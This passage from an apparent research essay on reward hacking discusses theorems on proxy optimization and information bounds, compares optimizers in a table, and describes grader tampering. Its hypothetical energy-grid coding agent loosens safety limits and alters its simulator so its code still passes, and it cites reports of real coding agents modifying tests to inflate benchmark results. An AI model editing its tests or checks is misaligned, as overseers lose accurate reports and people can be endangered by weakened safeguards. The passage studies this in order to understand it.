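The bound also depends on how much of the outcome the agent controls. If the outcome is an answer to one fixed question, a language model can produce any answer, so $p$ is 1 and the proxy needs only about 9 bits, enough to identify one safe answer. The number of bits required becomes enormous only when the environment determines much of the outcome, as it does for an agent that acts in the world or has to respond to a great many situations.

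A third theorem is more encouraging. It limits the agent's KL divergence from harmless, uninformed behaviour, and it applies when some of that behaviour is better than the rest. For any information budget, however small, some proxy and some amount of optimization then give a better result than uninformed behaviour. This is consistent with the rise in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured before the fall, although the theorem does not identify a good stopping point.

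Marklund and colleagues leave two important cases open: a reward that people keep updating during training, and a system whose parameters are fixed once people start using it, as with most language models. Such a system does not explicitly maximize anything during use, although it might behave as if it did. So the theorem describes a near-perfect optimizer of a fixed proxy, and present-day policies may be far from that.

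### Graders that agents can change

There is some evidence of agents altering how their work is graded. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. They compare this with recent reports of real coding agents that modified tests to improve their benchmark results.

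The graders in these examples are written programs, not learned networks. Editing a test also differs from exploiting a reward model's errors, because it changes the grader itself, while a policy that finds a wrongly scored answer leaves the reward model unchanged. A language model that can only write answers cannot edit its grader. But an agent that edits a test has at least found the part of its environment that determines the result, which is closer to the planned exploit than to a gradual increase in answer length. The reports make it harder to assume that policies will continue to find exploits only by chance, but they don't show how often policies would deliberately look for errors in a learned reward.

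### The three optimizers compared

Like an unrestricted adversary, a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (last column of the table) doesn't have to stay near known examples, but it has a different goal and its search is much more limited. An agent that planned against its grader would have the same goal as the trained policy, but its search would not depend on what the base policy tends to produce or on the scores of outputs it had already tried.

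| | Norm-bounded adversary | Unrestricted adversary | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A given input | None required | The base policy's habits |
| Limits | A fixed distance from that input | None on the input, though time and access may be limited | The outputs it samples, and often a KL penalty |
| Goal | An error | An error | A high score, through quality or error |
| Feedback | Often the network's gradients | Anything from a few queries to full access | Usually only the scores of its own outputs |
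| Repetition | Usually attacks a finished network, many times per input | May return with a new attack after each defence | Many updates against one reward model, which the developer may also retrain |
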